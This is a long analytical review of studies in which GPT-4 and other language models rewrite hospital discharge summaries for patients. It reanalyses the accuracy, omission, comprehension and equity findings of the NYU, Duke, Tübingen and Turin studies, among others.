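The residents' ratings were less encouraging. Residents gave full marks for accuracy in 54 of the 100 reviews. In the other 46 they noted some inaccuracy, and in 18 of those they raised a safety concern. They judged a summary more wrong than right in only one review. On completeness, they found every element in 56 reviews, one incomplete element in 26, and two or more in 18. In 43 reviews they said the patient had undergone a procedure, and in 17 of those they marked that part of the summary as incomplete.

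Although 54 of the 100 reviews gave full marks for accuracy, just 14 of the 50 summaries got full marks from both residents assigned to them. The two residents agreed on whether a summary deserved full marks only 48% of the time, or for 24 summaries. The other 26 summaries each got full marks from only one resident, which accounts for 26 of the 54 full marks. The remaining 28 must have come from 14 summaries that got full marks from both residents, which leaves 10 that got them from neither.

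Both reviewers agreed that 14 of the 50 summaries (28%) were completely accurate, and at least one reviewer gave that rating to 40 (80%). The true share could be near either end, depending on whether the stricter residents were catching real errors or objecting to trivial ones. Two people who each gave full marks at random 54% of the time would agree about half the time (0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50). The residents did no better than that, so their ratings are almost useless for telling which summaries were accurate. With two reviewers per summary, the 18 safety concerns could involve anywhere from 9 to 18 summaries (18% to 36%).

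The hospital's announcement did not mention this. NYU Langone Health reported that 54% of the notes received the best accuracy rating, and inferred that doctors would not need to edit more than half of them. The senior author, Jonah Feldman, added that overseeing the tool takes "very little" work. But the researchers had not measured how long corrections took or how many each summary needed.

The study also had no human-written plain-language versions for comparison, so it is unknown whether a busy doctor with one page to fill would have scored above 54. A later NYU study, *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, compared a model's accounts of the hospital stay with physicians' accounts. Across 100 admissions, residents edited a smaller percentage of the model's accounts than of the physicians'. Those accounts were for clinicians, though, and a text that satisfies a clinician may not be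 clear or complete enough for a patient.

### Omissions, fabrications and near-truths

Of the 46 reviews that noted an inaccuracy, 24 cited omissions, 4 cited fabrications, and 18 fit neither category. One summary gave chest pain as the reason the patient came to hospital, although the original never mentioned chest pain. Another included an infection for which there was no evidence in the record. A third described an improvement in the patient's dizziness that was not in the record. The researchers also classed the wrong laboratory numbers and abbreviations in the fourth summary as fabrication.

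Of the fabrications, the reviewers considered only the invented chest pain a safety risk, so the other 17 safety concerns must have come from omissions and the mixed category. Zaretsky and colleagues nevertheless write that fabrications worried them more, and they may be right about the harm a bad fabrication can do.

An example from the mixed category shows why. One plain-language version said that the hospital "gave water pills for heart problems" and listed "heart problems" among the problems of the stay. The doctors had in fact restarted water pills (diuretics, which make the body shed fluid) that the patient usually took. A reader could easily conclude that their heart had begun to fail, because the summary presented an old prescription as a response to a new problem. Someone checking the summary phrase by phrase might miss the error, since the record contains both the pills and the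 heart condition.

The paper describes only one omission in detail. The summary left out nausea and vomiting as part of the reason for admission, along with two nonspecific findings on scans. The scan findings may be missing because of the tool's design rather than a model error, since the team had decided to exclude diagnostic studies and removed unwanted sections before giving the model the text.

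The prompt probably caused many of the other omissions. Dividing 338 words among eight elements leaves about 42 words for each, which is very little for a five-day stay with several diagnoses. The reading-grade target also encourages omissions, because leaving out a difficult finding lowers the grade. Zaretsky and colleagues likewise attribute much of the omission to the prompt, which they had tuned for readability and understandability.

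### Whether access to the original makes omissions safe

Zaretsky and colleagues argue that omissions are less risky than fabrications because patients can still see the full discharge summary. This argument has some merit. The next doctor will work from the original, so a finding left out of the patient's page can still inform the patient's care. Someone who would never have read the original is no worse off with an incomplete page, whereas an invented diagnosis could do more harm than having no page at all.

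But patients won't look for missing information unless they suspect something is missing, and a fluent one-page letter gives them no reason to. Those who do look will find an original summary that scored 13% for understandability. Conventional letters also did worse in a test with readers. Adults recruited online in Italy had a median comprehension score of 2 with a conventional discharge letter and 4 with a GPT-4 version, according to *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*.

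The argument works for facts that only a clinician will use, such as the details of an operation, but not for anything the patient has to act on or watch for. If a scan found something that needs checking in six months and the hospital forgets to book the appointment, the patient may be the only person who can notice, and only if the page mentioned it.

### Longer versions lose less

A German study suggests that the one-page limit did more harm than the simple language. In May 2024, Rust, Frings and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 cardiology summaries from nine hospitals (*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 2025). They asked it to explain each summary in simple language twice, once with the whole text and once section by section within a single chat. Twelve physicians rated the results, three for each version.

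| | Original | Whole text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 287 | 382 | 866 |
| School grade (a German readability formula) | 13.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Ratings that agreed the text was correct | – | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | – | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | – | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | – | 88% | 97% |

The section-by-section versions were more than twice as long as the others, probably because explaining a term takes more words than using it. They were more complete and slightly easier to read, though with so few summaries, the difference in completeness was not quite statistically significant. The model left out medicine doses only when it received the whole text at once. The physicians worried that patients might find the texts too long, and 866 words is three times the length of the original.

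The 85% doesn't show progress over NYU's 54%, because Rust's physicians only had to agree that a text was correct, whereas the NYU figure counts reviews that found no inaccuracy at all. GPT-4o still made serious mistakes. One physician complained that two of a patient's blood vessels "WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". The researchers had removed dates to protect privacy, which may have led the model to mistake an old problem for a current one. Patients who delete dates before pasting a record into a chatbot could get the same kind of error.

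Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, measured the losses more directly, using research abstracts instead of patient records. They had six models rewrite 100 abstracts for different reading levels and lengths. GPT-4 then broke each text into facts linking a disease to something else, such as a cause or a drug, and the researchers checked which facts remained. On average, the models lost about half of the facts and added about 10%. Versions for middle-school readers lost 6 to 13 percentage points more than versions for postgraduates, and shortened versions lost more than expanded ones. Prompts targeting the kinds of facts most often lost made no significant difference.

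The loss of half the information in simplified abstracts is a poor guide to what a discharge letter would lose, because abstracts contain many research details that a patient's version should leave out. In the study by Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues, GPT-4o's summaries of real notes were about 88% complete. A more useful finding from the abstracts is that even the versions written at postgraduate level lost a great deal, so simple language can't be the only cause. Asking for longer texts also carries a risk. When Chen and Wang did so, the DeepSeek models added far more unsupported material than the other models did.

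Human editors tend to lengthen a text when they simplify it. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, compared two mid-sized models with human experts on biomedical abstracts. The experts' versions were about 9% longer than the originals, while the models' were 15 to 17% shorter, although the prompt had prohibited summarising. The models scored better on Flesch-Kincaid, but the humans scored much better on the Dale-Chall formula, which checks whether words are on a list of those familiar to American schoolchildren. A hospital that chose by Flesch-Kincaid grade would have preferred the models.

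Stricter instructions can make a model's summaries more faithful to the record but harder to read. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) generated 500 artificial menstrual-health records and had three models summarise them. With a basic prompt, 26% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support in the record, and it omitted 22% of the important fields. When it was given rules about sticking to the evidence and a set of plain definitions, those rates fell to 15% and 13%, but the reading grade rose from 7.4 to 10.3. The smallest model omitted slightly more under the rules. Software did all the scoring, and nobody checked its scores against expert judgement. It can count a paraphrase as an omission. Some of the rise in reading grade came from medical terms that the summaries explained, which the formula still penalises.

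A sixth-grade reading level may therefore be the wrong target for a medical record. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that models improve readability scores but do not reliably reach that level, even with general leaflets. For scan reports, *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* cites a finding that rewritten versions stay accurate only at about grade 11, the level of NYU's original summaries. It seems better to decide first which facts to keep, then explain them as clearly as possible, at whatever length that takes.

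### Small models on hospital computers

NYU could use GPT-4 because it had a licensed version that met US privacy rules. Many hospitals cannot send records to an outside company and have limited computing power, so they look to small open models. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), Xu, Pythoud and colleagues had six such models write patient-friendly versions of 14 French-language discharge letters at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. No model's versions scored as easier to read than the originals on a French readability index, and some scored as harder. Two clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone. They rated completeness and the accuracy of diagnoses as neutral to satisfactory, but gave lower ratings to the parts a patient most needs to get right, the treatment plans and patient instructions.

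The Lausanne team gave the models instructions without examples, so six weeks of prompt work like NYU's might have helped. Researchers at Carlos III University in Madrid trained small models for the task. Their study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) carries the university's account of it. Accessibility experts wrote three plain-language versions of each of 50 medical reports, and the researchers used these to train and test models from four families. Models from all four families still removed details that patients needed, invented or altered facts, and wrote disjointed text. The account gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Paloma Martínez, one of the researchers, concluded that human oversight "remains essential".

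None of these evaluations tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably invent fewer details and are less likely to confuse an old blockage with a current one. But even a better model, like any writer, would have to choose what to include, because most of a complicated hospital stay won't fit on one page.

### NYU's trial with patients

When the 2024 results came out, NYU Langone Health planned to ask patients about to go home whether physician-checked versions were clear and helpful, and to start a larger pilot by that summer. It later ran a randomised trial (NCT06711458). According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, 61 inpatients took part. One group received the standard discharge documents, and the other also received a GPT-4 version. BiotechHunter's page of the same title lists the trial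 as running from 29 January to 22 May 2025. NYU does not appear to have published results in the year and a half since.

Even a positive result would leave several questions unanswered. With about 30 patients in each group, the trial would probably detect only a large difference. Patients knew which documents they had received, which could affect any ratings they gave. The GPT-4 group also had an extra document to read, so better understanding in that group might come from having a one-page summary, whether GPT-4, a nurse or a template produced it. The trial admitted only patients who could read English.

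## Duke: whether rewritten notes narrow gaps between patients

The NYU ratings came from doctors, so they did not measure how much patients understood or which patients benefited most. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, with 553 patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The patients understood GPT-4's versions much better than the originals, and Black patients gained more than White patients. But everyone in the study used the patient portal and read the notes the researchers gave them, while many patients neither use a portal nor read their notes.

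### Eight summaries and four questions

The researchers chose a representative discharge summary for each of four common reasons for admission: pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). They removed identifying details by hand and had GPT-4 rewrite each summary. According to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, each participant read two originals and two rewritten versions, chosen at random. Since everyone read both kinds, differences between people cannot explain the overall gain.

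The researchers asked GPT-4 for "a detailed summary" for a patient with low health literacy. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025) summarises a talk in which they said they had tried prompts that focused only on simpler language or on avoiding jargon. They preferred a prompt that focused on meaning because GPT-4 then more often defined concepts and explained their implications. NYU's prompt had set a reading grade and a one-page limit.

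After each summary, participants answered four multiple-choice questions, worth one point each, about why the patient had come into hospital, what happened during the stay, which medicine to take after going home, and why the patient needed to see a specialist. Participants also rated their own understanding and confidence, and the researchers recorded how long they spent on each summary. Kumar and colleagues give the averages in their slides.

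| | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured comprehension (out of 4) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Perceived comprehension (out of 16) | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Reading time in seconds | 324 | 158 |

Confidence also rose, from 4.3 to 6.3. The slides give the maximum score as 8 in one place and 12 in another, but 8 is almost certainly right. The score adds up four ratings on a three-point scale, so a maximum of 12 would require scoring each from 1 to 3, making the lowest possible total 4. An average of 4.3 would then mean that nearly everyone chose the lowest answer almost every time, which is hard to believe of people who rated their understanding at 12.6 out of 16.

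Those self-ratings were much too high. With the original summaries, participants rated their understanding at 79% of the maximum score but answered only 48% of the questions correctly. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a study that collected only self-ratings would have reported an 18% improvement, whereas test scores improved by 61%.

The result comes from many readers but only four rewritten notes, which GPT-4 produced with a prompt the team had chosen for its good output. Each note had only four questions, so GPT-4 could have left out an important finding without lowering any reader's score.

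### What an interaction effect is

To find out whether some groups gained more than others, the researchers used regression models with interaction terms. In simplified form, a model comparing Black and White patients looks like this:

Score = a + b × rewritten + c × Black + d × (rewritten × Black)

"Rewritten" is 1 for a GPT-4 version and 0 for an original, and "Black" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White patient. White patients average a on the originals and gain b from the rewriting. Black patients' average on the originals differs by c, and they gain b + d. The interaction effect, d, is the extra gain for Black patients. If d is zero, the rewriting helps both groups equally and the gap between them stays the same. NoteAid's definitions had roughly this effect on the hospital participants and online workers who tested them.

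In preliminary figures from Duke, Black patients scored 0.63 points below White patients on the original notes and 0.22 points below them on the rewritten notes. The gap narrowed by 0.41 points, or about 65%.

Rewriting the notes narrowed the gap in measured comprehension between Black and White patients but did not close it, although Kumar and colleagues claim in their heading that it "eliminates race disparities." Black patients got about two more questions wrong than White patients for every three original summaries they read, and about one more for every four or five rewritten ones. The slides give no margin of error for the remaining gap of 0.22 questions per summary, so the true gap could be somewhat larger, or close to zero.

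The researchers had also adjusted the 0.63 for other factors linked to health literacy, and they describe race as an independent factor. The adjustment is not enough to show this, because two people with the same degree may have attended very different schools, and a few questions about education and confidence would not measure that difference.

### Which groups gained more

2 Minute Medicine reports that Hispanic patients and people with little health knowledge also gained more than others. Only 2% of the participants, about 11 people, were Hispanic, so the finding about them is very uncertain.

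The finding about health knowledge has a different weakness. Kumar and colleagues measured health literacy with three self-ratings instead of a test. The share of people who rated themselves low was 10% for confidence in filling out medical forms, 30% for confidence in understanding health information, and 73% for knowledge of health sciences or medicine. With so many people in the low-knowledge group, the comparison is mostly between ordinary people and a minority who know some medicine, so it is weak evidence that the least able readers gain most.

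A larger survey by Serna, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco, provides better evidence on literacy, using lung cancer screening reports. According to *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, the people who rated their own English lowest improved most on the comprehension questions. Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* reports that people with lower health literacy also benefited most. However, they did not gain more on every comprehension measure, and few of them took part.

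The design could also have exaggerated the gains. *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that all 1,815 online volunteers read each original report before the ChatGPT version. Anyone may do better on a second attempt, and people who struggled the first time have the most room to improve. Duke's design largely avoids this problem because its participants did not all read the original first.

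*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) describes a test with 800 patients in which simplified scan reports improved both measured and perceived comprehension. More educated patients still understood more. Among patients with similar education, older ones understood more than younger ones. A gap also remained after rewriting in the Duke result. The 800-patient test suggests that hospitals should not expect one plain-language version to suit everybody.

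In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) had 314 patients in Milan compare radiologists' reports with 50-word ChatGPT versions. The patients preferred the ChatGPT version in 63% of comparisons. Better-educated patients tended to prefer it more often, although the trend was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the Duke results, because liking a text is different from understanding it. But a difference in preference could matter if patients have to choose whether to open the plain-language version.

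### Whether the test had too low a ceiling

A test with a maximum score of 4 can shrink the measured gap between groups, because people who already do well have less room to improve. If White patients reached the maximum more often, the test would miss anything further they had understood, and the remaining gap would look smaller than it was.

The slides do not include averages for each group, but these can be estimated from the overall average and the reported gap. About a third of the participants were Black. If the rest scored like the White patients, White patients would have averaged about 2.10 on the original notes and Black patients about 1.47. On the rewritten notes, the averages would be about 3.17 and 2.95.

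On these estimates, White patients lost 1.90 points on the original notes and recovered 1.07 of them (56%) with the rewritten notes. Black patients lost 2.53 points and recovered 1.48 (58%). The rewriting therefore removed a little over half of the errors in both groups, and Black patients gained more points because they had made more errors on the originals. There is no evidence in these estimates that GPT-4's style suited Black readers especially well.

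A patient who learns which medicine to take after a stroke still benefits, whether or not other patients already knew. Any explanation that removes the same share of everyone's errors will also narrow the gap between patients, measured in points.

The test was probably also too easy for the strongest readers of the rewritten notes. Readers of the rewritten notes averaged 3.1 out of 4, or about 78% correct. If answers to the four questions were independent, 36% of these readers would have got all four right, compared with 5% of those who read the originals. The real shares were probably higher, because people who get one question right tend to get the others right too.

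One way to allow for the ceiling on scores is to count right answers per wrong answer, which has no upper limit. Based on the estimated averages, White patients gave 1.1 right answers for each wrong one on the original notes and Black patients gave 0.58, a ratio of 1.9. On the rewritten notes, the figures were 3.8 and 2.8, a ratio of 1.4. The gap still narrows, so the ceiling probably doesn't account for all of the narrowing. Harder questions would be a better test than this calculation. Very easy questions can't reveal differences in understanding. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, people found the follow-up date equally well in both letters because both stated it plainly.

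A small gain can have a main cause other than a high starting score. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 803 online workers, more than 80% of whom had a degree, either a brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Those with the original averaged 5.61 out of 7, and those with the simplified version averaged 5.78. The simplified version recovered only 12% of the points missed with the original, against 57% at Duke, so there was plenty of room left for improvement. The workers earned 25 cents each and may not have read closely, and the single report tested may have been unusually easy or hard to improve.

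### Who was missing from the study

Kumar and colleagues recruited participants through MyChart, Duke's patient portal, between December 2023 and February 2024. Participants had to be able to read English, and none had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. The researchers acknowledge that recruiting through the portal probably selected people with better health literacy. Only 29% of participants lacked a bachelor's degree, compared with a majority of American adults.

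Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were more often Black or without a bachelor's degree. This does not undermine the comparison between original and rewritten notes, because each remaining participant read both. But the Black patients and less educated patients who finished may have been more persistent or more confident readers than those who left. If people left because the text was too hard to read, the study underrepresents people who struggle with such text.

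The participants read about strangers, whereas patients reading their own discharge summary usually know why they went to hospital, so a rewritten version might help them less with that question. However, someone who has just come home after a stroke may find a difficult document even harder than a healthy volunteer would, and so might benefit more from a rewrite. The study did not measure health outcomes, such as missed doses or readmissions. Kumar and colleagues leave the effect of better comprehension on outcomes for further research.

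### A narrower gap among readers can leave the population's gap unchanged

The Duke figures cover only people who read the text, but a hospital that wants to reduce inequality also has to consider patients who never open it. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* describes "intervention-generated inequality", which occurs when a health intervention does more for people who were already better off. The review cites a model by Veinot and colleagues in which such inequality can arise at four stages: whether people can get a tool, whether they start using it, whether they keep using it, and whether it works for them, which is the only stage the Duke study tested.

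Differences at the earlier stages can be large. *Patient Portal Activation Disparities by Ward, Census Tract, and Zip Code* (Streicher, 2026) examined the records of 72,417 neurology patients at two hospitals in Washington, DC. Among these patients, 76.1% of White patients and 57.0% of Black patients had logged into the portal at least once. Among those who lived in the city, the figures were 87.1% and 51.1%.

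Combining these rates with the estimated Duke scores gives a rough idea of the effect on a whole population. Suppose everyone who has ever logged in reads the discharge summary, and everyone else learns nothing from it and scores zero. The average score for all patients is then the share who have ever logged in multiplied by the readers' average score.

| All patients, including non-readers | White | Black | Gap |
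|---|---|---|---|
| Washington area, original notes | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Washington area, rewritten notes | 2.41 | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| City residents, original notes | 1.83 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| City residents, rewritten notes | 2.76 | 1.51 | 1.25 |

The gap in understanding falls by two-thirds among patients who read their notes, but it barely changes across all patients in the Washington area and grows among city residents. Both groups understand more than before, but a larger share of White patients read their notes and so benefit.

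The calculation is crude because patients may log in without reading their discharge summary, and a nurse or relative may explain the stay to someone who never logs in. The answer also depends on how one measures inequality. In the Washington area, the average for Black patients rises from 52% to 70% of the White average, so the relative gap narrows even though the gap in points hardly changes. Still, Duke's two-thirds does not show how much a hospital could reduce inequality among its patients.

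Patients with a portal account may still not see the plain-language version. At two children's hospitals, researchers from Stanford and Duke added an AI-generated, plain-language page to every scan report on the portal. Families opened the standard report for 50.5% of scans but the plain-language page for only 9%, according to AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*, so more than four-fifths of the families who looked at the report never saw the explanation. If the families who did see it were mostly confident readers, the page could have widened the gap in understanding, even if it was most useful to less confident readers.

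Research on other health technology also suggests that gaps between groups appear mainly when people decide whether to start using it. *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors* reviewed 88 studies of diet and exercise apps. Younger and better-off people were generally more likely to start using the apps, but they did not go on to use them more or benefit more from them. An exercise app is very different from a discharge summary, but the pattern fits the Duke and Washington figures, in which people who read the text do well and the larger differences are in who reads it.

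How a hospital delivers the plain-language version may therefore matter as much as how well the model writes it. Kumar and colleagues propose building a "translate" feature into Epic, the record software behind MyChart. Patients would have to log in, find the note and use the feature, and the children's hospitals' experience suggests that few would. In their 2025 talk, the researchers also discussed the advantages of preparing explanations in advance instead of sending patients to a chatbot. A professional can check a prepared text, and the patient has less to do. A hospital could also print the text and give it to every patient at discharge. This would reach patients without a portal account, but it wouldn't help those who need the text in another language.

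## Tübingen and Turin: what readers still miss in rewritten discharge letters

Duke's patients understood more of a summary after GPT-4 had rewritten it, but four multiple-choice questions could not show what they still missed. Multiple choice also lets readers recognise an answer they could not have given unprompted. Researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany instead asked people to write down what they had learned from a discharge letter. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's versions helped most with medicines and least with lifestyle advice. Readers of those versions still left out almost a quarter of the points that mattered for their safety.

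### What people wrote down in Tübingen

The researchers invented three discharge letters, for patients with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Each contained 24 points that doctors considered essential for self-care at home. Half were facts to remember, and half were matching points to understand, usually the reasons for those facts. *What's Going On With Me* (Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the team made the letters, gives some of these pairs. One patient had to collect urine for 24 hours because the doctors wanted to rule out a hormonal cause of the high blood pressure. Another had to avoid ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys.

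The readers were 48 actors who had trained to play patients. Each took on one of the three cases, read either the original letter or GPT-4's version, and answered open questions about it in their own words. They then did the same with the other version. They could look back at the text throughout. They did slightly better on their second attempt, but the order of the versions was random, so this should not have favoured either one. Two clinicians, who did not know which letter an answer came from, marked each point as fully stated, partly stated or missing.

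| Share of points that readers stated in full | Original letter | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Facts to remember | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| Points to understand | 32.4% | 40.2% |

The share of missing points fell from 34.8% to 24.3%. Medicines probably improved most because the original letters listed them in a condensed table with no explanation, whereas GPT-4 explained in full sentences what had changed and what each drug was for.

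Readers' understanding of how to prevent complications improved more than is apparent from the table. Readers of the original letters missed 51% of these points altogether, and readers of GPT-4's versions missed 37%. Most of the difference came from an increase in partial answers. Whether a partial answer is enough depends on the point. For example, someone who knows that low blood sugar is dangerous, but not that trembling can be a sign of it, may not act in time. The share of lifestyle points that readers missed hardly changed (30% against 29%).

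### Facts and reasons

GPT-4's versions helped readers with facts and reasons about equally, so readers still did worse on reasons. At least half of the readers missed each of six points in these versions, and five of the six required understanding. The hardest points included what to do about symptoms of low blood sugar, that a statin (a cholesterol drug) can cause muscle problems, and that dehydration puts the kidneys at risk.

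Holderried and colleagues explain this with cognitive load theory, which holds that people can work with only a little new information at a time. Simpler wording and a clearer layout free up attention, but the reader must still connect a symptom with a cause and an action. The researchers suggest adding pictures, short videos or a conversation in which patients repeat the instructions in their own words. They did not measure cognitive load, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

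The test may explain part of the result. A person who wrote "avoid ibuprofen" may have known why but seen no need to say so, and the clinicians would then have marked the reason as missing. Medically wrong answers were rare with both letters, which fits omission better than widespread misunderstanding. The scores for reasons therefore probably underestimate what readers understood.

The reasons for instructions still matter, because no letter can list every situation. A patient with kidney disease who remembers only "no ibuprofen" might buy naproxen, a similar painkiller with the same risk. A patient who knows that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys is more likely to ask a pharmacist first.

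### Five points that GPT-4 dropped

GPT-4 left out 5 of the 72 points when it rewrote the letters, and Holderried and colleagues excluded these from the scores for both versions. That is a fair way to test whether new wording helps people understand information that both letters contain. But it favours GPT-4's versions as a test of what patients learn from the whole letter, because only readers of the originals could have found the five missing points.

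A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With 48 readers and 24 points each, there should be 1,152 ratings per version. The analysis kept 1,073, so the exclusion removed 79. Suppose readers of the original letters would have done as well on the five points as on the others, and readers of GPT-4's versions would have missed all five.

| | Original letter | GPT-4's version | Difference |
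|---|---|---|---|
| Fully stated, as published | 38.5% | 45.7% | 7.2 points |
| Fully stated, with the dropped points | 38.5% | 42.5% | 4.0 points |
| Missing, as published | 34.8% | 24.3% | 10.4 points |
| Missing, with the dropped points | 34.8% | 29.5% | 5.2 points |

On these assumptions, about half of the benefit disappears. If nobody had noticed the five points in the original letters either, the gain in fully stated points would be 6.7 percentage points, close to the published figure. The gain would disappear entirely only if almost everyone had stated them in full, which is unlikely given how readers did on the other points. Some people also read the original first and could have remembered a dropped point when they answered questions about GPT-4's version. Holderried and colleagues repeated their analysis with all 72 points and found the same overall pattern. GPT-4's versions therefore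 probably helped, but by less than the headline figures.

The three letters in the experiment may also have been better than average. Eisinger and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each original five times, and none of the 15 versions was complete. Eleven of the 72 points were missing from most versions. Nine of those were points to understand, and six concerned preventing complications. So GPT-4 was most likely to omit the kind of information that readers were most likely to miss even when it was included.

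The 15 versions also contained 31 medically incorrect sentences, about two per letter, and 22 of these were information that GPT-4 had added. In one original letter, an ultrasound of the pancreas showed no sign of a mass. GPT-4 rewrote this as the pancreas having no issues, although the scan had ruled out only a tumour.

### Turin: better understanding at the same readability score

A larger Italian project found a bigger improvement with a simpler test. Fabrizio Bert and colleagues at the University of Turin published it in September 2026, using data from 2023, as *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*. They invented a letter about a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, and had GPT-4 rewrite it, leaving the result unedited. They tested the two letters on 341 adults recruited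 through social media, and a longer pair on 791 medical and nursing students.

Among the adults, the median score was 2 out of 5 with the original letter and 4 with GPT-4's version. Even the students, who were training to work in hospitals, had trouble with the original, a standard discharge letter. Their median score was 3 out of 6 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version.

Each participant read only one version of the letter, depending on whether their age was odd or even. This is not true randomisation, because anyone who knows the rule can predict who will get which version. But the rule would have been hard to exploit, because the survey was automated and participants did not know there were two versions. People aged 41 are also unlikely to read very differently from people aged 42. In the adult study, more people with a health background received GPT-4's version, but the advantage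 remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Dropouts are a greater worry. About 26% of the adults in each group did not finish the comprehension questions. Bert and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's advantage would disappear if every dropout who was given its version had scored 0 and every dropout who was given the original had scored 5. Since that is very unlikely, dropouts might have changed the size of the gain but probably did not cause it.

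The improvement hardly showed up in the Gulpease index, an Italian readability score from 0 to 100 on which higher means easier. GPT-4's version for the adults scored 48.6 and the original 49.9. For the students, the figures were 49.1 and 48.7. GPT-4 also didn't simply cut the text for the adults, whose two versions had 365 and 388 words. It had been instructed to use simpler language, organise the text more clearly and explain things explicitly, but the index does not measure organisation or explanation.

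A text can therefore become much easier to understand without its readability score changing. In Tübingen the score rose from about 40 to about 60 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where 100 is easiest. The tests were too different to compare the gains directly, but a hospital that judged the letters by readability alone would have approved Tübingen's versions and rejected Turin's.

The only item without a significant gain in Turin was the follow-up date, which both letters stated plainly. But simplifying a difficult document does not always improve understanding much. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT that covered several kinds of document, correct answers about discharge summaries rose from 61.8% to 88.7%. For pathology reports, which readers had understood least, they rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%,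 and that difference was not statistically significant.

### Mixed evidence on equality

In the Turin study of adults, rewriting the letter narrowed the gap between people with and without a health background. With the original letter, the median score was 3 for those who had worked or studied in health care and 1 for everyone else. With GPT-4's version, the medians were 4 and 3.5. Lay readers of GPT-4's version therefore scored about as well as readers with a health background did on the original. After adjustment for other differences, people without a health background gained 1.67 points and those with one gained 0.46.

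The results for education are less encouraging. Education made no significant difference among readers of the original letter, but among readers of GPT-4's version, people with a university degree scored higher than those who had not gone beyond middle school. The most likely explanation is that the original was too hard for a general education to help much, and that once GPT-4 had removed the medical language, better-educated readers could draw on more of what they had learned. If so, everyone may have gained, but people with degrees gained more.

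However, this is weak evidence of a widening gap. Bert and colleagues analysed the two groups of readers separately, and a result that is significant in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. A direct test of the difference requires an interaction term like the one in the Duke analysis.

People with "sufficient" health literacy (a mean above 3 on the HLS-EU-Q6 questionnaire) did better with either letter, so rewriting did not remove that advantage. People whose first language was not Italian did significantly worse with the original, but the disadvantage was weaker with GPT-4's version. The study included only people proficient in Italian, so it provides little evidence about patients who can barely read the hospital's language.

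Conversation may do more than text for people with little schooling. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, physicians explained the hospital stay and then used teach-back, in which patients repeat the information in their own words. Patients who had completed only elementary school improved most in three of the four areas tested, while those with postgraduate degrees improved most in the fourth, medication changes. A physician who hears a wrong answer can try another explanation, which isn't possible with a letter. But people who start with lower scores also have more room to improve.

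Neither the Tübingen nor the Turin project tested people reading about their own illness. Most of the Tübingen actors had a degree, and Holderried and colleagues expect that real patients, who may be ill or frightened, would understand less of both versions. *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge* describes a randomised trial with heart patients in Germany. Those who were posted an automatically generated plain-language letter as well as the usual one rated their own health literacy higher than those who received only the usual letter. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials planned in Dresden. Before a consultation, neurosurgery patients would receive an AI version checked by medical staff. The trials would mainly test whether this improves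 the conversation with the doctor.

### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Testing letters on people is slow. The Tübingen comparison needed 48 readers and more than 2,000 ratings for just three pairs of letters, and a hospital would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model or the prompt. Some researchers therefore prompt an LLM to play a patient, such as a 65-year-old woman with little education, and answer questions about the letter.

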